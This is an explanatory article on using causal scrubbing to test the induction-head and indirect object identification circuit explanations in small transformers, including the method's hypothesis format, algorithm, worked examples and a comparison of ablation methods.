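# Using causal scrubbing to teach the testing of induction and indirect object identification hypotheses

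## The two circuits and the informal explanations given of them

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing explanations of how a neural network produces its output. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published it in December 2022. To test an explanation of some behaviour, the tester replaces the network's internal values wherever the explanation implies that doing so should not matter, then measures how much of the behaviour remains. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the internal parts of neural networks as well as their outputs.

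Researchers at Redwood used causal scrubbing to test two explanations that were already well known. The first covers induction heads, components of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. The second covers indirect object identification (IOI), as in completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The induction explanation recovered 35% of the relevant loss, and two versions of the IOI explanation recovered 50% and 22% of the measured behaviour.

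Each explanation describes a circuit, a set of components and connections inside a model that together carry out some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists both circuits among the work that brought this kind of analysis to language models, and returns to induction heads in three case studies. The induction test used a small two-layer model with only attention heads. The IOI test used GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019.

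### How a transformer predicts the next token

Both models are transformers, the usual architecture for language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the name "Dursley" becomes three tokens: " D", "urs" and "ley". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

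Log loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

In the text "Mr. Dursley waved to Mrs. Durs", the right next token is "ley". The example is shortened from one in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's account of the induction test. At each position in the text, the model holds a vector, or list of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. A final matrix turns the vector at the last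 position into logits. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate one component's contribution and swap it while leaving the rest alone.

In most transformers, each layer has MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately, and attention heads, which move information from one position to another. In the example, the vector at the last "urs" initially contains no information about the earlier "Dursley", and only an attention head can bring it there.

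An attention head moves information between token positions using queries, keys and values, which are vectors it computes from the residual stream with learned matrices. It computes a query at the position receiving the information, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights a₁, a₂, … that add up to 1. The head then computes the weighted sum of the values, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the receiving position. The queries and keys therefore determine how much each position contributes, while the values determine what information it contributes. The model also receives information about each token's position, so a head can learn to attend to the preceding position regardless of which token is there.

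### The induction explanation

An induction head acts on the pattern A B … A. At the second A, it attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. In the running example, A is the first "urs", B is the first "ley", and the last "urs" is the second A, which Redwood's researchers label A′. The usual explanation has three steps.

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from B to A, and writes A's identity into the residual stream at B. The vector at "ley" now also records that "urs" came just before.
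2. An induction head in the second layer forms its query at A′ from the token "urs". Its key at B reflects what the previous-token head wrote there, which is also "urs". The two match, so the head attends to B.
3. The head's value at B carries the identity of "ley". The head copies it to A′, and the logit for "ley" goes up.

The first step is needed because a single head scores a pair of positions using only the contents of those two positions. The score cannot reflect what preceded the token the head might attend to unless an earlier head has copied that information into the token's position. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Their one-layer models had cruder copying heads, which attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next according to general statistics of the language.

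Elhage and colleagues first used attention patterns, which show how strongly a head attends from each token to each other token. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, certain second-layer heads attended to earlier copies of the token about to appear. The researchers then fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though knowing which words usually follow others is no help on such a sequence. Finally, they examined the weights. Copying and matching both need a matrix that maps a token roughly onto itself, and mostly positive eigenvalues are a sign of such a matrix. The induction heads' eigenvalues were at the positive extreme for both copying and matching, though they caution that eigenvalues are an imperfect summary.

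Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) built a much larger case in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, drawing on 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. (An ablation removes a component's output or replaces it with something uninformative.) They were after a broader claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the fall in loss as a model gets further into a text. They offered six arguments, among them these:

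- Induction heads appeared in the same narrow window of training in which in-context learning rose sharply, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in units of log loss.
- When the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could draw directly on the preceding token, even one-layer models acquired in-context learning.
- When they knocked out the induction heads of small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

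Olsson and colleagues described their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones. Redwood later tested a model of the first kind, so there was good reason to believe that induction heads matter a great deal in it. The three-step mechanism had narrower support, mostly from reading the weights of a few small models.

### The IOI explanation

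Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the IOI circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers). In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the four named positions are IO, the indirect object "Mary"; S1, the first "John" (the subject); S2, the second "John"; and END, the final "to".

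The researchers scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 prompts generated from templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

In the informal explanation of indirect object identification, the model finds the names in the sentence, detects which one occurs twice, suppresses it, and copies the remaining one. Wang and colleagues assigned these steps to seven classes of attention head.

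| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | the token after S1 | Copy the identity of "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | S2 | Attend to S1 and signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | S2 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | END | Attend to S2 and steer the name movers away from "John" |
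| Name-mover heads | 3 | END | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | END | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | END | Take over the copying if the name movers are knocked out |

In the example, the duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" (S2) back to the first (S1). The induction heads attend from S2 to "and", the word after S1, because a previous-token head has copied information about "John" to that position. In the standard account, an induction head would then promote "and" as the next token, but here its output indicates the position of S1. The S-inhibition heads move this signal from S2 to the final position (END), where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend more to "Mary" than to either "John".

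The main evidence came from path patching. Wang and colleagues ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced a head's output, along one chosen route, with its output on a version of the sentence that used three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. A large fall in the logit difference meant that the route mattered. They worked backwards from the logits, finding first the name movers, then the S-inhibition heads that shape the name movers' queries, and then the heads that feed into the S-inhibition heads.

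The researchers also checked each class of heads separately. The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. All three scored above 95% on a test of whether a head would reproduce whatever name it attended to, while an average head scored below 20%. The S-inhibition heads carried two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. When the researchers altered them separately, the position signal had more than twice the influence of the name signal.

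The explanation also predicts that a second mention of "Mary" should disrupt the circuit, which is supposed to work by detecting the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding another "John" instead caused no similar increase.

To test the circuit as a whole, they replaced the activity of every head outside it with an average and found that 87% of the logit difference remained. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found discrepancies as large as 3.09, compared with the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. The paper reports this as a gap in the explanation, but the circuit still became a standard example. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit analysis,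 calls IOI the most-replicated task in circuit discovery and uses the head classes above to check whether six circuit-finding algorithms identify the right components.

### How an explanation can be right in outline and still leave much out

When ablating a component hurts performance, the researcher learns that the component matters, but not what fed into it. Similarly, an attention pattern shows where a head attends, but not what later components do with the result. Someone could confirm that a previous-token head and induction heads exist, and that removing either hurts performance, and still be wrong to think that the induction heads take their keys only from the previous-token head.

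Another problem with the informal explanations is that their steps may hold only most of the time. Redwood's researchers chose the previous-token head in their two-layer model by eye, from its attention patterns. It mostly attended to the previous token, but from " to" it sometimes attended to the current token, and from " Barcelona" it put substantial weight on the marker at the start of the text. Small departures like these add up when an explanation depends on several steps. If three steps each held in 80% of cases, independently of one another, all three would hold together in only about half.

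The induction papers reported signs of additional mechanisms from early on. Elhage and colleagues found a software bug after publication, and the corrected diagram showed that two of their induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olsson and colleagues described heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They also saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head copies the position of the previous A and the induction head attends to the position after it. These findings are compatible with the three steps, but they mean that induction heads do more than those steps describe.

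Wang and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in the IOI explanation, which covers only attention heads even though the model also needs its MLP layers for the task. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together lowered the average logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The researchers also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

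The circuit is also an average over one family of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that an IOI circuit found automatically in GPT-2 using two-person prompts had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on three-person ones. The circuit kept only 5% of the model's connections, and a larger one might transfer better. Still, a single diagram of "the IOI circuit" may combine several mechanisms that differ between sentence types.

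The roles in the table are open to revision. Wang and colleagues described the backup heads as taking over when the name movers are removed, and guessed that this behavior came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) give a different account in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, where they varied the strength of the signal by degrees instead of deleting it. Of the ten heads in the IOI circuit that their intervention could reach, seven responded in proportion, and all seven already opposed the name movers in the untouched model. Removing the name movers' signal also removes that opposition, and the result looks like a repair. On this reading, "backup" is a misleading name, although the heads and the effect of ablation are the same.

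Both explanations are hard to grade because it is unclear what they rule out. For example, "the induction head matches on what the previous-token head wrote" can mean that nothing else contributes to the match, or only that the previous-token head's output contributes the most. Attention patterns and single ablations are consistent with either reading.

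## Turning an explanation into a hypothesis that can be tested

Before running causal scrubbing, the tester has to state which parts of the model matter, what information each one carries, and which parts do not matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the main account of the method, defines a fixed form for this statement.

### The parts of a hypothesis

The tester begins with a dataset D and a function f that gives a number for each item in D. The goal is to explain the average of f over D. Usually f contains both the model and the measure of its performance. If an item x consists of an input z and a correct answer y, then

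f(x) = loss(model(z), y)

and the tester wants to explain why the average loss is as low as it is.

A hypothesis about f has three parts, written (G, I, c):

1. G is a computational graph of f. Its nodes are computations, and its edges show which results feed into which computations. G must produce exactly the same output as f on every input.
2. I is the interpretation graph, the simple computation that the tester believes the model carries out.
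3. c is a mapping that pairs each node of I with its own node of G. It pairs input with input and output with output. It also preserves edges, so if one node feeds into another in I, their partners in G must have the same connection.

In Redwood's illustration, z is three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and y is true or false. G has three nodes, A, B and C, that take the numbers as input, and a final node that combines their results. I has one node for "z₁ is greater than 3", one for "z₂ is greater than 3", and one that checks whether at least one of these holds. The mapping pairs these three nodes with A, B and the final node, and leaves C unpaired.

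The mapping implies only that when two inputs have the same value at a node of I, their activations at the partner node in G are interchangeable. For example, z₁ is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the tester can run the model on (5, 6, 7), insert the activation that A has on (8, 0, 4), and expect the same performance. The mapping does not specify how A stores its answer, which could be a single number or a long vector.

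This claim is weaker than "A represents whether z₁ is greater than 3". If A instead recorded whether z₁ is at most 3, it would sort the inputs into the same two groups, and the hypothesis would allow the same swaps. Redwood Research considers the weaker claim enough for a meaningful test, though not enough to exclude every wrong hypothesis.

Under the hypothesis, everything in G that the mapping leaves out is unimportant. C has no partner in I, so the tester can give it the activation it has on any other item in D. The same applies to edges: A receives all three numbers, but its partner in I depends only on z₁, so the tester can take A's z₂ and z₃ from other items. "Unimportant" here means only that f does not depend on any information in C's output about the current input. The model may still need C to output something typical.

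The computation in I does not have to solve the task perfectly. If "at least one number is greater than 3" sometimes disagrees with y, the hypothesis implies that the model gets those items wrong.

### Rewriting the model's graph

A standard diagram of a transformer shows each attention head as one node. That is too coarse for the induction explanation, which gives separate accounts of the head's query, key and value. Redwood's method lets the tester replace the model's graph G with any graph that gives the same output on every input. *Causal scrubbing: Appendix* lists the common rewrites, which are copying a node, merging several nodes into one, and splitting an activation into parts that add up to it.

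Copying a node makes it possible to state claims about paths. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give a small example, a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input. The whole network computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. The tester can give each appearance its own label:

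f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are the same text, the output is the same as before. The tester can now express the claim "f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output" by putting a different text in x₃ alone. f₀'s direct contribution to the output stays intact because it has its own copy of the input, x₁.

The tester can separate a head's query, key and value in the same way, by giving each its own copy of everything upstream and then feeding different texts to the three copies. Positions are also easy to separate, because the tester can write a head's weighted sum as the term for one position plus the sum of the rest.

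Sometimes the tester has a theory of what a component outputs, but the theory is only approximate. In that case the tester can write the component's output a as an estimate b plus an error:

a = b + (a − b)

Redwood's researchers split the output of three heads in the first layer of their induction model into an estimate b and an error. These heads mostly attend to copies of the current token, so b was what each head would output if it attended only to the current position. The researchers hypothesized that only b matters, so they replaced the error with one from another text. If the estimate is poor, the error contains something important, and replacing it lowers performance. This split also helps with continuous quantities, because causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs with exactly equal values at a node of I, and two inputs rarely agree exactly on a quantity such as a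 proportion.

The freedom to rewrite G is a problem because a lookup table that lists the output for every input is a permitted rewrite of any model, yet it explains nothing. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), an earlier draft of Redwood's account, calls rewriting "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". In response, the published appendix states that causal scrubbing is meant to check a given interpretation and does not ensure that the interpretation is mechanistic.

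The dispute continued in the comments on Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev's *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (2023). One participant worried that, with arbitrary rewrites, a hypothesis is no longer a precise claim about the original computation. Another saw no reason to treat the usual division into heads as correct. Both points are reasonable, but the rewrites differ in how far they depart from the model. Separating a head's inputs or positions only isolates quantities the model already computes. The model may never compute an estimate such as b on its own, so a tester who uses one should report it as part of the hypothesis.

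### The induction explanation as five claims

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* turns the explanation "the induction head finds the earlier copy and predicts what followed" into claims about a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. It numbers layers and heads from zero, so head 0.0 is the first head in the first layer. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 are the induction heads, and 0.0 is the previous-token head.

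They began by rewriting G so that the two induction heads formed a separate node from the other six heads in their layer. The other six always receive the actual text, so the hypothesis covers only the information that reaches the induction heads. They then split the induction heads' input into query, key and value, and within each separated the token embedding from the output of the first-layer heads.

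For each actual text, they drew one other text from the dataset to supply everything that the hypothesis treats as unimportant.

| Claim | Taken from the actual text | Taken from the other text |
|---|---|---|
| The value depends only on the token at that position | Token embedding | Output of all first-layer heads |
| The query depends only on the current token | Token embedding | Output of all first-layer heads |
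| The key depends only on the previous-token head | Output of head 0.0 | Token embedding and output of the other seven first-layer heads |
| Head 0.0's attention pattern does not depend on the text | Nothing | Attention weights of head 0.0 |
| Only the preceding position matters to head 0.0 | What head 0.0 reads at the preceding position | What head 0.0 reads at every other position |

In "Mr. Dursley waved to Mrs. Durs", the query at the last "urs" combines the real embedding of "urs" with first-layer output from, say, a sports report. The value at the earlier "ley" combines the real embedding of "ley" with first-layer output from the same report. If the explanation is right, using the sports report's first-layer output should not change the prediction.

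The last two claims refine the claim about the key. Without them, the tester would be claiming only that the induction heads rely on head 0.0, and not that head 0.0 works as a previous-token head. Let aᵢⱼ be the weight that head 0.0 gives to position j from position i, and let vⱼ be what it would copy from position j. Its real output at i is the sum of aᵢⱼvⱼ over all positions j up to i. With a prime marking quantities from the other text, the hypothesis permits the tester to replace that output with

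a′ᵢ,ᵢ₋₁ vᵢ₋₁ + the sum of a′ᵢⱼ v′ⱼ over all other j

Only vᵢ₋₁, the information from the preceding token, still comes from the actual text.

Head 0.0's attention pattern varies between texts. The hypothesis allows for this and implies only that the variation does not help the induction heads predict the next token. Every swap also preserves information about position, because this model adds the same positional information to queries and keys at a given position in any text, in both layers.

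Together, the five claims mean that when an induction head at position i scores an earlier position j, the only information it can use from the actual text is the token at i and the token just before j. Those are the two tokens it would need to compare to find a repeat. But the hypothesis doesn't require the head to look for identical tokens. A head that attended to whatever followed a synonym of the current token would satisfy all five claims, and so would a head that used the value to make some other prediction instead of copying it.

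The reason is that Redwood's researchers used a very simple I. They did not write it out in full but described it as G without the unimportant edges, with every node passing on its inputs unchanged. Chan and colleagues make the same point about the claim about values, where I omits only the edge from the first layer to the induction heads' value input. The hypothesis identifies the paths that matter but does not specify what the model computes along them. The evidence that induction heads match and copy identical tokens still comes from attention patterns and weights.

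### More and less specific hypotheses

To test a hypothesis that only identifies important paths, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching, which they describe as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. Path patching needs only two texts per run, one for the important paths and one for the rest.

A more detailed hypothesis would specify what the nodes compute. For induction, I could include a node for "the token before j is the same as the token at i" and pair it with the attention score. The tester could then swap scores between any two cases where this node has the same value, even if the tokens were different. This would test the part of the explanation that uses the word "finds", which the five claims do not test.

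Redwood Research tested hypotheses of this more specific kind on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers first claimed that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and one checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The researchers then added accounts of where these heads get their information. The score was 88% with only the account for the first two heads, 84% with only the account for the third, and 72% with both. That last test combined activations from up to 51 different strings in a single run.

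More specific hypotheses tend to score lower because they permit more swaps. A detailed hypothesis that scores 72% may therefore reflect more understanding than a vague one that scores 88%. Redwood's researchers prefer specific hypotheses, other things being equal, but the method has no formula for weighing specificity against the score.

### What the English sentence left open

The five claims are one reading of the sentence about induction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, wrote a different reading for a two-layer model of the same design. Their version scored 28% and the version above scored 35%, but the two figures measure different things because the researchers made different decisions.

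The first difference is which positions the previous-token head can use. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allowed it to use the current token or any earlier one, whereas the five claims restrict it to the preceding position. Both groups began by taking "the earlier copy" to mean a copy of the current token alone, though it could also mean a copy of the last few tokens.

The word "finds" in the sentence also doesn't specify whether the query comes directly from the embedding or passes through first-layer heads. Someone could accept the informal explanation and still expect several first-layer heads to contribute. Both groups started with the sparsest option, the direct path, and added other paths later.

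The choice of dataset determines which behaviour the hypothesis is about. Redwood's researchers used passages of web text whose last token was on a list of tokens after which induction tends to help. They did not check whether induction gave the right answer in each passage, because they also wanted to explain how the model decides when to use it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used all of the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web documents. A dataset could also include or leave out "soft induction", in which the model matches similar tokens.

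The word "predicts" does not specify a metric. Both groups measured the loss on the token that came next, so a path that only moves probability between wrong tokens counts as unimportant. A tester who compared the model's full set of probabilities would have to explain those paths too. Redwood's researchers compared the average loss before and after the replacements, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged the size of the change on each token, so that a better prediction on one token could not offset a worse one on another.

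Finally, the tester must decide whether to draw unimportant inputs from the same text or from different ones. Suppose four activations are unimportant, two feeding into one node and two into another. The tester could draw all four from a single text, use one text for each pair, or use four texts. *Causal scrubbing: Appendix* treats all three as reasonable experiments that test slightly different hypotheses. Using more texts breaks more correlations between activations, so it tests a more specific claim.

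Redwood's standard algorithm uses one text for each group of unimportant inputs to the same node. In the appendix, Redwood argues against always sampling a separate text for every input, because the result would then depend on how the tester had drawn the graph. For example, a layer would need one text if shown as a single node but eight if shown as eight heads. In the induction experiments, both groups used a single other text throughout each run.

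### The same decisions for indirect object identification

The informal explanation of IOI also fits in a sentence: "the model detects which name occurs twice, suppresses it, and copies the other". To test it, someone would have to settle at least the following.

| Decision | Options for the IOI sentence |
|---|---|
| What a node holds | The repeated name itself ("John"), or its place in the sentence (first or second name) |
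| Positions | Whether the signal about repetition exists only at the second "John", or also at the word after the first "John" |
| Paths | Whether the S-inhibition heads affect only the name movers' queries, or also their keys and values, and whether routes through MLPs count |
| Dataset | Whether to include both orders of the names, prompts with three people, or natural text |
| Metric | Logit difference or log loss, compared on average or prompt by prompt |
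| Unimportant inputs | One other prompt for every head outside the circuit, or a different prompt for each |

The content of the nodes matters more here than it did for induction, because "detects which name occurs twice" describes a computation as well as a path. If the node represents the repeated name, the tester can swap in activations from any prompt that repeats "John", wherever the name appears. If it represents the name's position, the tester can use a prompt that repeats "Tom", as long as "Tom" is also the first name to appear in the sentence. The S-inhibition heads carry both signals, but the position signal is stronger, so a hypothesis that includes only the name would probably do badly.

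The word "directly" can also be ambiguous in a hypothesis. When Wang and colleagues measured one attention head's effect on another, they froze the other attention heads but let the MLPs recompute their outputs. Their "direct" paths between heads therefore include any route through MLPs. A tester who treated those routes as unimportant would be testing a stricter hypothesis than the evidence supports.

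The dataset also limits which swaps are possible, since the tester needs other prompts with the same value at each node. Redwood Research notes that web text probably contains only one passage with a particular first name at three given positions and a particular last name at three others. The tester can instead generate as many matching prompts as needed from templates, but the result then applies only to sentences like the templates.

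### Relation to causal abstraction

Other researchers had developed a similar way of stating hypotheses. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a more detailed one, and uses it to describe many interpretability methods, including path patching and causal scrubbing. The simple model corresponds to I, and the neural network to G.

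The main operation in their framework is the interchange intervention, which runs a model on one input while setting some of its internal values to those from another input. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. On (1, 3, 5), the intermediate sum is 4 and the answer is 9. On (4, 5, 6), the intermediate sum is 9. If the tester runs a simple model of the hypothesis on (1, 3, 5) but sets the intermediate sum to 9, the answer becomes 14. The tester then makes the matching swap inside the network and checks whether the network also outputs 14. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the simple model give the same output.

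Causal scrubbing performs the same kind of swap on the network but never intervenes on I. As Geiger and colleagues point out, it uses I only to choose inputs that agree on a given value. In the addition example, it could replace the activation from (1, 3, 5) with the one from (2, 2, 6) because both intermediate sums are 4. The output should then stay at 9. It would never make the swap that should produce 14. However, causal scrubbing gives each path its own copy of the input, so it can mix more inputs in a single run. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev show that each approach accepts some explanations that the other rejects.

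Geiger and colleagues' version of the causal scrubbing algorithm also draws a separate input for each unimportant connection, whereas Redwood's uses the same one for all unimportant inputs to a node. The reasoning in Redwood's appendix implies that the two versions test slightly different hypotheses even when G, I and c are the same.

The frameworks also require different amounts of detail from the tester. Interchange intervention accuracy compares the answer I produces with the network's. The I that Redwood's researchers used for induction produces no answer to compare, because its nodes only pass information along. To test the induction explanation with Geiger and colleagues' method, the tester would first have to specify how the head chooses a position and what it predicts from there.

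## Running the test and computing the score

Once the tester has written down G, I and c, a program can work out which replacements the hypothesis permits and make them. Redwood Research compares a hypothesis to a blacklist because it rules out certain replacements and permits all the others. The program makes as many permitted replacements as it can in a single run, because a hypothesis may pass when each is made separately but fail when they are made together.

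### Working backwards from the output

The program first draws a random item x from the dataset D. This reference input supplies the correct answer for the run. The program then works backwards from the output node of G, choosing a source for everything that feeds into each node. The nodes that feed directly into a node are its parents.

Suppose the program has reached a node whose partner in I is n. It treats each parent p of that node as follows:

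- If p's partner in I feeds into n, then p is important. The program draws a new input at random from all the items in D that have the same value as x at p's partner. It then repeats the whole procedure at p, with the new input in place of x.
- Otherwise p is unimportant, and the program gives it the activation it has on a random item r. All the unimportant parents of the same node share one r.

The recursion stops at the input node, where the program returns whichever input it has reached. Each node then computes its activation from what its parents returned, and the output node produces one number, usually a loss. The program repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the results. In pseudocode:

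```
scrubbed_average(D):
    repeat many times:
        x = random item from D
        record scrub(output node of I, x)
    return the average of the records

scrub(n, x):                     # n is a node of I
    if n is the input node: return x
    r = random item from D       # shared by unimportant parents
    for each parent p of c(n) in G:
        if p = c(q) for some parent q of n:
            x_new = random item from D with x's value at q
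            value[p] = scrub(q, x_new)
        else:
            value[p] = activation of p on r
    return the output of c(n), computed from value
```

Two important parents of the same node usually receive different new inputs, and their own parents receive other new inputs. As a result, a run can combine many inputs even when the hypothesis is simple. A run can also be slow because the program visits each node once for every path from it to the output. Redwood Research acknowledges that in the worst case the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of I.

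In a later comment, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, considered whether a simpler method would have been enough. He concluded that it would not, because the main contribution was a single number for a whole explanation, and he saw no way to compute one without making every replacement at the same time.

Redwood Research proves that each input the program draws is, taken alone, a typical draw from D. The reference input is typical because the program chose it at random. The program then swaps it for a random member of the group that shares its value at some node. The swap leaves the size of each group unchanged, and every member of a group is equally likely, so the new input is typical too. The same argument covers every later step. The replacements do change which activations occur together. The scrubbed run keeps the correlations that I describe and makes everything else as random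 as it can. Redwood states this formally as a result about maximum entropy.

### A case to work by hand

Suppose every item in a dataset has two features, a and b. Each feature is independently "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The label is "yes" if at least one feature is "yes".

In the model, component A reads a, component B reads b, and component D outputs "yes" if either A or B is "yes". A final node compares D's output with the label and returns 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the error rate, which this example uses instead of log loss to keep the arithmetic short.

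The original model makes no errors, so its error rate is 0.

For a baseline, the tester shuffles the labels, so that each output is compared with the label of a random item. The output is "yes" 3/4 of the time, and so is the label. They disagree with probability

3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8

Now take the hypothesis that only a matters. In I, one node holds a and passes it to a node for the model's answer, which the hypothesis takes to be the same as a. B has no partner. A single run might go like this, writing each input as (a, b):

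1. The reference input is (no, yes), so the label is "yes".
2. D is important. The program draws an input with the same value of a, say (no, no).
3. A is an important parent of D. The program draws another input with a = no, say (no, yes), and A outputs "no".
4. B is an unimportant parent of D. The program draws any input at all, say (yes, no), and B outputs "no".
5. D combines "no" and "no" and outputs "no". The label is "yes", so this run counts as an error.

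If the input drawn in step 4 had contained b = yes, the answer would have been right. The results for the four possible reference inputs are as follows.

| a | b | Label | Scrubbed model's output | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | "yes" half the time | 1/2 |
| no | yes | yes | "yes" half the time | 1/2 |
| yes | no | yes | always "yes" | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | always "yes" | 0 |

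Each row is equally likely, so the error rate is (1/2 + 1/2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1/4.

To turn this into a score, Redwood's researchers calculate where the scrubbed model's loss lies between the baseline and the original:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

Here that is

(3/8 − 1/4) / (3/8 − 0) = (1/8) / (3/8) = 1/3

The hypothesis that only a matters recovers one third of the loss.

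The full hypothesis has a node for a, a node for b, and a node that combines them with "or". The reference input is (yes, no), whose label is "yes". For D, the program draws any input for which "a or b" is true, say (no, yes). For A, it draws an input that matches D's input on a, say (no, no). For B, it draws one that matches D's input on b, say (yes, yes). A outputs "no", B outputs "yes", and D outputs "yes", which is correct.

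Both features differ from those in the reference input, but the answer is the same. The answer stays the same in every run because A and B always receive their values from one input whose label matches the reference. The error rate is therefore 0, and the score is (3/8 − 0) / (3/8 − 0) = 100%.

This case is also useful for checking code. The pseudocode in the draft by Chan and colleagues contains a mistake that Redwood corrected before publication. It matches the new input to x at the current node n instead of at the parent q. At the final node, the full hypothesis predicts zero error for every item, so all items match and the program may choose any of them for D. Further mismatches follow at A and B. With the draft pseudocode, the scrubbed model has an error rate of 5/12, and the correct hypothesis scores −11%.

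### What to put in place of an unimportant activation

In step 4 above, the program replaced B's activation with the one B has on another input, which is called resampling ablation. Researchers had more often used zero ablation, which sets the activation to 0, or mean ablation, which sets it to its average over the dataset. Wang and colleagues used averages when they measured the IOI circuit.

These replacements can give very different results. Suppose the toy model codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and D outputs "yes" when A + B is greater than some threshold t. Any t from 0 up to, but not including, 1 makes D compute "a or b" perfectly, so we can't tell which t the model uses from its behaviour on real inputs. The next table gives the error rate after each type of ablation of B, first with b fair as before and then with b equal to "yes" in 90% of items.

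| Replacement for B | What D outputs | Error rate, b fair | Error rate, b "yes" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | the value of a | 25% | 45% |
| Mean, if t is below the mean | always "yes" | 25% | 5% |
| Mean, if t is at or above the mean | the value of a | 25% | 45% |
| Resampled | "yes" if a or a random b is "yes" | 25% | 9% |

With fair features, all the error rates happen to be the same. With uneven features, mean ablation gives an error rate of either 5% or 45%, depending on a threshold that doesn't affect the model's ordinary behaviour. B never outputs 0.9 on a real input, so nothing in training determined how D should respond to that value.

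Redwood's first objection to zero and mean ablation is that they give the model activations unlike any it normally has. The average of many activations may be far from all of them, just as the centre of a ring is far from every point on the ring. The ablated model could then do worse or better than it should, for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

The second objection is that mean ablation has an unpredictable effect on measured performance, even when the component is unimportant. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that predicts a number, and predicts higher numbers when one component is fixed at its mean. Mean ablation makes the predictions worse on data where the model usually guesses too high, so the component looks useful, but it improves them on data where the model usually guesses too low. Substituting a random activation from the dataset doesn't push the predictions in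 one direction like this.

Redwood's third objection is that a constant removes variation that other components may respond to. Suppose a model normally uses components M1 and M2, but has learned from training with dropout to use M3 when M2 is missing. If the tester sets M2 to zero, M3 takes over and performance barely falls, so M2 appears not to matter. If the tester instead gives M2 an activation from another input, the model uses it and gets the wrong answer. Redwood's researchers admit that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but the backup name movers in GPT-2 small compensate in a similar way when the main ones are removed.

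The same example also shows why resampling is a harsh test. It removes M2's information about the current input and also supplies information about another input, which the model uses as if it were about the current one. Zero ablation may be better for testing whether the model could work without M2. But causal scrubbing tests the claim that the model, as it stands, doesn't use M2's information about the current input, and resampling fits that claim more closely.

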